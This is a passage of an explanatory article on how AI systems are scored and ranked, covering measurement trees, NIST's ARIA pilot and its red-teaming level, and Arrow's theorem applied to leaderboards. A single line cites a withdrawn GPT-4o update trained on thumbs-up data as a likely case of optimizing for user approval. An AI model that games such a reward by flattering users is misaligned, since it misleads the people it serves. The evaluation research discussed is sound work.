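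Each column in the council's table is already a summary. Suppose A scores 95, 90 and 50 for three communities, and B scores 80, 75 and 70. A has a higher average than B (78.3 to 75.0) but a lower minimum (50 to 70). Disaggregated reporting gives all six scores, so residents can look up their own community.

Reporting scores separately makes them noisier and the report longer. Scores for small communities come from few testers, and the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low, just as the best of many private arena tests tends to be too high. Three measures for ten communities and five kinds of goal make 150 numbers per system, so a salesperson could find a flattering one for almost any product.

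Publishing raw and style-adjusted arena rankings side by side is a modest version of the same approach, with only two numbers per model.

### Measurement trees

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, propose a way to keep both the summary and the details. A measurement tree is a metric laid out as a hierarchy. The data are at the bottom, and each node above them stands for a construct. The value $v$ of a node comes from the values of its children through a summary function $F$:

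$$v = F(v_1, \dots, v_k)$$

They illustrate this with four data points, 1, 3, 2 and 2. The last row below combines their alternative grouping with the mean.

| Grouping | Summary function | Middle nodes | Top node |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} and {2, 2} | Mean | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 2} | Maximum | 3 and 2 | 3 |
| {1} and {3, 2, 2} | Mean | 1 and 2.33 | 1.67 |

If these are risk scores, the maximum keeps the worst result visible at the top, while the mean lets good results offset it. The grouping matters too. In the last row, the single 1 counts as much as the other three data points combined.

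Each node can use a different summary function, such as a weighted average, a classifier, or a language model that writes a summary in words. These choices involve the same value judgements as a weighted sum, but a reader can see where each judgement is made and disagree with it.

Comparing two whole trees is harder than comparing two numbers. Under the definition that Greenberg and colleagues give, both trees must have the same structure and the same summary functions. Tree $M_1$ then ranks no higher than tree $M_2$ only if this is true at every node $k$:

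$$M_1 \le M_2 \iff v_1(k) \le v_2(k) \text{ for every } k$$

They prove that this gives a partial order, which is consistent but leaves some pairs unranked. If the council built a tree with equal weights at the top, C's top node would be higher than A's (80 to 66.7), but A's benefit node would be higher than C's, so neither tree would rank above the other. The council could get a full ranking by comparing only the top nodes, but it would then be relying on a single score again. The tree would show how that score was reached, but the council would still have to choose a rule for combining the measures.

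### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US agency NIST tried out measurement trees in the pilot of its program Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Mark Przybocki, who heads the division responsible for ARIA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that one number is often not enough to describe how well complex AI systems perform. With a tree, evaluators can look at a specific behaviour or an overall score.

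Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organizations submitted seven applications. The tests used three scenarios. NIST (2025) explains in its report on the pilot that each scenario was a harmless substitute for something more serious.

| Scenario | What the user wants | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Information about a series without plot spoilers | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
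| Meal Planner | A recipe that fits a diet or other preferences | Risks of personalization, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Help with planning a trip | Confident false statements |

The testing had three levels. In model testing, NIST ran a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for instance by getting it to reveal the end of a series. In field testing, people used the application for its ordinary purpose. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues in total, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

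NIST combined the labels and questionnaires into a measurement tree called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. The published examples cover three applications, each on a different task. The overall score is the highest of the scores from the three testing levels. The last row instead gives their mean, calculated from the published scores.

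| | Travel planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Overall if NIST had used the mean | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

NIST warns that comparisons across the columns are not meaningful, because both the application and the task differ. The tree is more useful for finding out where one application's score comes from.

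The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, which used eight scripted prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs. Annotators gave its answers 9.00 for problems with basic functionality and 7.00 for poor response quality. People who used the application found much less wrong with it, and their questionnaires gave a score of 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed mistakes the annotators caught, that the application may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. They also note that the high scores come from small samples. Reporting only the 6.30 would leave out the users' lower score, the possible reasons for the difference, and the small sample sizes.

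Small technical choices also affect the scores. For the TV application, the field testers' five questionnaire items scored 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0. NIST used the median, 5.00. Using the mean, 3.33, at that one step would cut the application's overall score from 4.29 to 3.55. The top score would then come from red teaming instead of field testing, so a developer would probably fix a different problem first.

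The pilot also counted guardrail violations, in which an application either released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. Of the 267 annotations that NIST describes as calibrated, 49 (18%) recorded a violation. Of the 630 non-calibrated annotations that gave a definite answer, 185 (29%) did.

#### Limits of the pilot

The user questionnaires came from only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and the scores have no margins of error. Greenberg and colleagues say they avoided ranking the models for this reason. In its planning slides, *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, NIST said that the index would cover seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, but the published trees cover only whether an application is valid and reliable.

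NIST also decided which questions would count towards that construct only after the testing. It wants to make this decision when designing future evaluations, which would give evaluators less room to pick questions that produce a convenient result. The index has not yet been formally validated, so the pilot shows that evaluators can build such a tree, but not that its scores predict how well an application will perform in real use.

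A buyer can't treat a low score as official approval either, because NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the program for oversight or certification. According to GovCIO Media & Research, later versions will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own risk tolerance.

In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an AI application and gives guidance on planning one. This is a step from a one-off pilot towards a procedure that others can repeat. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, from the same summer, also organizes results by measurement domain (UMBC, 2026).

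### What Arrow's theorem says about leaderboards

People sometimes cite a famous result by the economist Kenneth Arrow as proof that no fair leaderboard can exist. Arrow's theorem, from 1950, is about turning several rankings into one. It was meant for voters and candidates, but measures can play the part of voters and AI models the part of candidates. With at least two measures and three models, no method can meet all of these conditions:

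- It works for every possible combination of rankings (universal domain).
- It always produces a complete ranking without contradictions (social ordering).
- If every measure puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking (weak Pareto).
- The order of two models depends only on how each measure orders those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single measure always decides the result (non-dictatorship).

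A leaderboard that uses only rankings must therefore break at least one condition for some possible set of results. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found examples in HELM MMLU, a set of results for 23 older language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, three of the models ranked as follows:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
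| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

If each measure has one vote, none of the three models wins overall, because GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

Averaging the ranks avoids cycles but breaks the independence condition. For world history, the researchers ranked 15 models by their average rank for accuracy, speed and brevity, then added Llama-2. Llama-2 was less accurate than all the others, faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it moved Claude down a place on speed but left GPT-3.5 where it was. As a result, Claude dropped from third to fifth overall, falling below GPT-3.5. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

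#### What the theorem doesn't rule out

Arrow's theorem covers only methods that discard the size of the gaps between models, so it doesn't imply that every leaderboard is arbitrary. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) contrasts Arrow's setting with that of Amartya Sen, who in 1970 studied methods that also use the strength of each person's preferences. A weighted sum of scores similarly uses the size of the gaps, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it. But Sen showed that the impossibility returns if points on different scales can't be compared. The council has the same difficulty when choosing weights for benefit and safety.

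The theorem also requires a method that works for every possible combination of rankings, and real measures don't produce every combination. Gordienko and colleagues tested whether voting by measure gave a consistent ranking for many groups of models and sets of measures. It did in 93.65% of 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. Cycles still turned up somewhere in 51 of the 57 subjects when the researchers searched for them. The results depended on which measures had a vote:

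| Measures | Consistent ranking |
|---|---|
| Three accuracy measures | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy measures and one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One accuracy measure and two of efficiency | 80.84% |

The high figures are less reassuring than they look because the accuracy measures check the same answers in slightly different ways, so two of them will usually agree and outweigh any other measure. The ranking is consistent mostly because it is a ranking of accuracy. The study also does not measure safety or harm to communities, where conflicts may be sharper.

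Single-peakedness is one structure that guarantees a consistent result, at least with an odd number of measures. It means the models can be put in an order where each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The council's three systems have this structure in the order A, B, C, because benefit ranks A highest and safety and community both rank C highest. Voting by measure then ranks C first, B second and A third.

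The council's problem comes from its choice of measures, not from Arrow's theorem. Two of its three measures concern harm, and the number of measures given to each concern acts as a hidden weight. If the council split benefit into three measures, such as time saved, tasks completed and satisfaction, and all three ranked the systems in the same order, A would win by three votes to two.

When voting does produce a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other one in direct comparison. If there is none, the evaluator can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and let the buyer choose from that shortlist. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tasks. Voting gave a full ranking on 40 datasets and a clear winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist excluded at least one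 model.

### The case for one ranking

A partial order leaves some systems unranked against each other, but a buyer still has to choose. The council will sign one contract, and a regulator has to allow a product or not. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, expects businesses and governments to need good measurement when they decide how to adopt AI. NIST also plans to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

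Readers of a profile of separate scores still apply their own weights, often without noticing. A councillor who is short of time may look only at the first column and choose A, which amounts to giving benefit a weight of 1. Publishing a formula at least lets the public see the weights and object to them.

A ranking also requires tests that are similar enough to compare. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) argues that fair comparison would help with large purchases, but that evaluations often use scenarios too different to allow it. How similar the scenarios must be is still an open question. The paper offers a repeatable way to write them. Experts in financial services described how their organizations use AI, naming the users, intended outcomes, possible harms and measures of success. A language model then helped expand these descriptions into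 107 detailed scenarios, and people reviewed each stage. The council would have much better grounds for a ranking if vendors all tested on the same scenarios instead of each writing their own.

### The case against one score

A single score hides the judgements that went into it. The council's residents might see only that C scored 80 and A 66.7, and conclude that C is the better chatbot. They couldn't tell that A is more useful to most people who ask it something, or that another defensible set of weights would have put A first. A public leaderboard makes this worse, because it applies the same weights to a hospital, a games studio and a city council.

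A single score also gives developers a target. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The withdrawn GPT-4o update, trained partly on thumbs-up data, is a likely example.

When measures are combined into one score, such as usefulness minus risk, a developer can make up for lower safety with higher benefit. Setting a minimum safety score, such as 75, prevents this trade below the minimum but encourages developers to stop improving safety once they reach it.

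Greenberg and colleagues suggest that measurement trees may make gaming harder, because they are transparent, don't force a full ranking and can include reports from real users. The pilot didn't test this, and its own tree has a weak point. The meal planner's overall score is the maximum of three levels, and the highest comes from eight prompts that NIST has now published. If NIST reused them, the developer could cut the score from 6.30 to 3.39 by improving only the answers about hamburgers. Using new prompts in each round would help.

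Publishing separate scores reduces developers' incentive to sacrifice one quality, such as safety, to improve another, because readers can see the drop. But developers can still game individual scores, for example by making answers longer to raise users' ratings.

The council can rank the systems and limit these problems if it publishes every score along with its rule and shows how much the weights would have to change for another system to win. It should also choose the rule before it sees the test results. Each of the three systems wins under some reasonable-looking rule, so a council that waits for the results can decide which system it wants and then pick the rule that selects it.
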